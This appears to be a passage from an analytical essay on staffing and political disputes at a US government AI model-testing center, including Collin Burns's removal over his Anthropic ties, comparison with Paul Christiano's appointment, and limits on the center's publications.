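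Some officials may still have thought of Anthropic and effective altruism as one thing. On 17 April, less than a week before Mitchell's article, the Washington Examiner reported that staff whom Jason Matheny had brought into the Biden White House "ultimately pushed for policies supported by Anthropic". The Examiner focused on Anthropic's interests, whereas Politico in 2023 had focused on Open Philanthropy's network and treated Anthropic as one of its connections. White House officials who read the Examiner article that week might have seen Burns as the next such hire, but there is no evidence that any did.

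Hegseth came closer to attacking beliefs that spring, when he told Congress that Anthropic was "run by an ideological lunatic". He did not say which ideology he meant, and his target was the company's chief executive, not CAISI. David Sacks, who had attacked effective altruism's donors most persistently, left his White House post in late March, according to Tech Brew. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as carrying on Sacks's work.

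Officials most likely objected to Burns's employment at Anthropic. Some of them may have been more hostile to the company because they disliked effective altruism, but nobody has reported that this was the deciding factor.

### Burns and Christiano compared

| | Paul Christiano, 2024 | Collin Burns, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who objected | Unnamed NIST staff, according to VentureBeat; later, Senate Republicans | The White House, according to the Washington Post |
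| To which tie | Effective altruism and longtermism; Senator Cruz also cited his old job at OpenAI | Recent employment at Anthropic |
| Evidence | Anonymous sources for the threats to resign; no documented resignation | Anonymous sources for the motive; Commerce confirmed that it chose someone else |
| Result | Commerce appointed him, and he was still an adviser in 2026 | Out within days |

The most important difference is probably how much power the objectors had. NIST's scientists could threaten to leave but could not overrule the Secretary of Commerce, and Cruz was in the minority party. The White House could tell the department to find someone else.

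The evidence is also stronger in Burns's case, because his removal is certain and only the reason for it comes from anonymous officials. Part of that reason is easy to check because his employment was a matter of record, whereas Christiano's critics had to argue from his forecasts, friends and funders.

Burns was also to run the whole center, while Christiano was one of several senior staff members and later an adviser. That might partly explain why officials were stricter with Burns. But once Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, he had a current tie to a company whose models the center tested, while Burns had only a past one. The administration seems to have accepted recusal for Christiano, and there is no report that it considered recusal for Burns. It most likely treated them differently because Christiano ranked lower and the government was not fighting OpenAI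 in court.

### Should a former Anthropic researcher have run the center?

There was a good case against appointing Burns, whatever the White House's motive. He had worked for Anthropic within the past year, so the federal impartiality rule would normally have kept him out of tests of its models. Stepping aside from one company's tests is much harder for a director than for an adviser, particularly when that company's newest model is the one that most worries the government. The published accounts do not say whether Burns still owned Anthropic shares, which would have restricted him further.

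Anthropic's competitors also had reason to worry. In May, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Under Burns, these companies would have been showing future products to an office run by someone who had recently worked for a rival. Keeping him away from Anthropic's tests would not have removed this conflict of interest, because a bad result for Google could help Anthropic.

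The dispute over export controls in June illustrates the trouble this could have caused. Commerce restricted Anthropic's new models because they could carry out cyberattacks, then lifted the restrictions after about two weeks. Anthropic said at the time that CAISI researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong" (Mitchell 2026, in *SCOOP*). With Burns in charge, the company would have been defending itself with findings from its own former employee's office, which might have convinced few people even if they were entirely correct.

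The case for keeping Burns was that he knew how advanced models work and how the companies that build them operate. A deputy could have handled matters involving Anthropic, as agencies arrange for other officials with conflicts of interest. Excluding Burns also did little to make the center independent of the industry, since it tests models only when companies cooperate. Gary McGraw, who runs a nonprofit for AI security, told Goldman that he feared "the foxes might be asked to guard the chicken house". He was objecting to relying on developers to manage risks inside their own models, a problem that would exist under any director.

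Burns's tie to Anthropic was a legitimate concern, but the administration's quarrel with the company is the more likely reason he lost the job. The administration could have cited a conflict of interest, but Commerce's statement mentioned no ethics problem. The White House's reported late discovery also suggests that nobody there had checked for a conflict before he was hired.

### Fall, Raman and the White House

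Fall had a more conventional background for a senior science official. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and held posts at the Office of Naval Research and in the White House. He had most recently spent nearly four years at MITRE, NIST's partner in two AI centers. This also tied him to an organization with business before NIST, but CAISI did not test MITRE's models, and coverage of his appointment included no objection to the tie.

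Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that no reason was available. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary, although the department's April statement called Fall the "next Director" without mentioning a time limit. Khanna cited public reporting that the White House had ousted him too. The department confirmed only that he had resigned. None of these accounts connects his departure with effective altruism or with any company.

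Arvind Raman became acting director. He was a former dean of engineering at Purdue University and had been sworn in as head of NIST three weeks earlier. Commerce expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but on 8 November ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the center still did not have one. By then the center's name had changed again, to CAISSI.

Officially, Raman leads the center. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes it as a research unit that reports directly to him. In practice he shares control with the White House, which planned in October to have three of the center's senior officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross. On 23 November, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, reported that Clayton would take over Cairncross's office temporarily while the Senate considered a permanent nominee. Clayton was already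 director of national intelligence and, since October, Trump's AI czar.

### Recruiting from a small field

The center already had few qualified candidates without ties to AI companies or Open Philanthropy. Burns's removal made the job riskier for candidates from companies, who might have to give up a well-paid job and sell shares for a post they could lose within a week. Candidates also cannot predict this risk, because it depends on politics. An Anthropic employee was unwelcome in April, and an employee of another company could be next if that company's relations with the government went bad.

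Choosing people like Fall avoids this problem but creates another. He had managed large research programs, but his published career does not suggest that he had tested AI models himself. That is acceptable if a director has enough specialists to rely on, but by the autumn the center had lost staff. Although NIST called it "a startup within government", the careers page updated on 30 September listed all six of its teams as not hiring. Because the freeze applied to every team, hostility to effective altruism or Anthropic cannot by itself explain it.

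### The limits on publishing and support from both parties

In June the center came into conflict with the White House over its work as well as its staff. Trump's executive order of 2 June directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to design classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Cairncross was among the officials behind the pause in CAISI's public reports, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Officials were increasingly worried that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some also thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

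Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June. Budd agreed that the NSA should have a role and that some information needed protection. He argued that published findings help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws. He asked the White House to let the center continue its mission and to allow publication "to the extent possible". He also said its work with the leading AI companies had made it a trusted resource. Two years earlier, Cruz had presented its closeness to those companies as a sign of regulatory capture.

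The pause was partial. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and in July the center and its British counterpart published a preliminary assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. NIST has also asked for comments by February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people with a task. The Associated Press therefore slightly overstated the pause when it reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. The restriction seems to have applied mainly to evaluations of American companies' models, which the public would need to judge whether the center favored anyone.

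In August, Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on censorship and Communist Party talking points in Chinese models. Trump's AI Action Plan had told the center to test for both and to publish the results as appropriate. Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the halt, the removal of Burns, and the disappearance of documents about testing agreements with companies. Neither Khanna nor Budd mentioned effective altruism, and Budd did not mention Burns.

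CAISI also had support from people and organizations with little else in common. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, still wanted to make it permanent, MeriTalk reported. OpenAI called for a stronger center. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, said the center didn't have enough funding, although Congress had approved up to $10 million for CAISI in January, along with $55 million for NIST's other AI research. Goldman noted that the think tank was comparing CAISI with similar institutes abroad.

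The center therefore had defenders in both parties while it was losing directors and control over its publications. Its supporters in Congress could write letters and approve money, but had not passed a law protecting its work or leadership. The Senate bill of 2024 would not have kept Burns in the job either, since it did not restrict the removal of a director.
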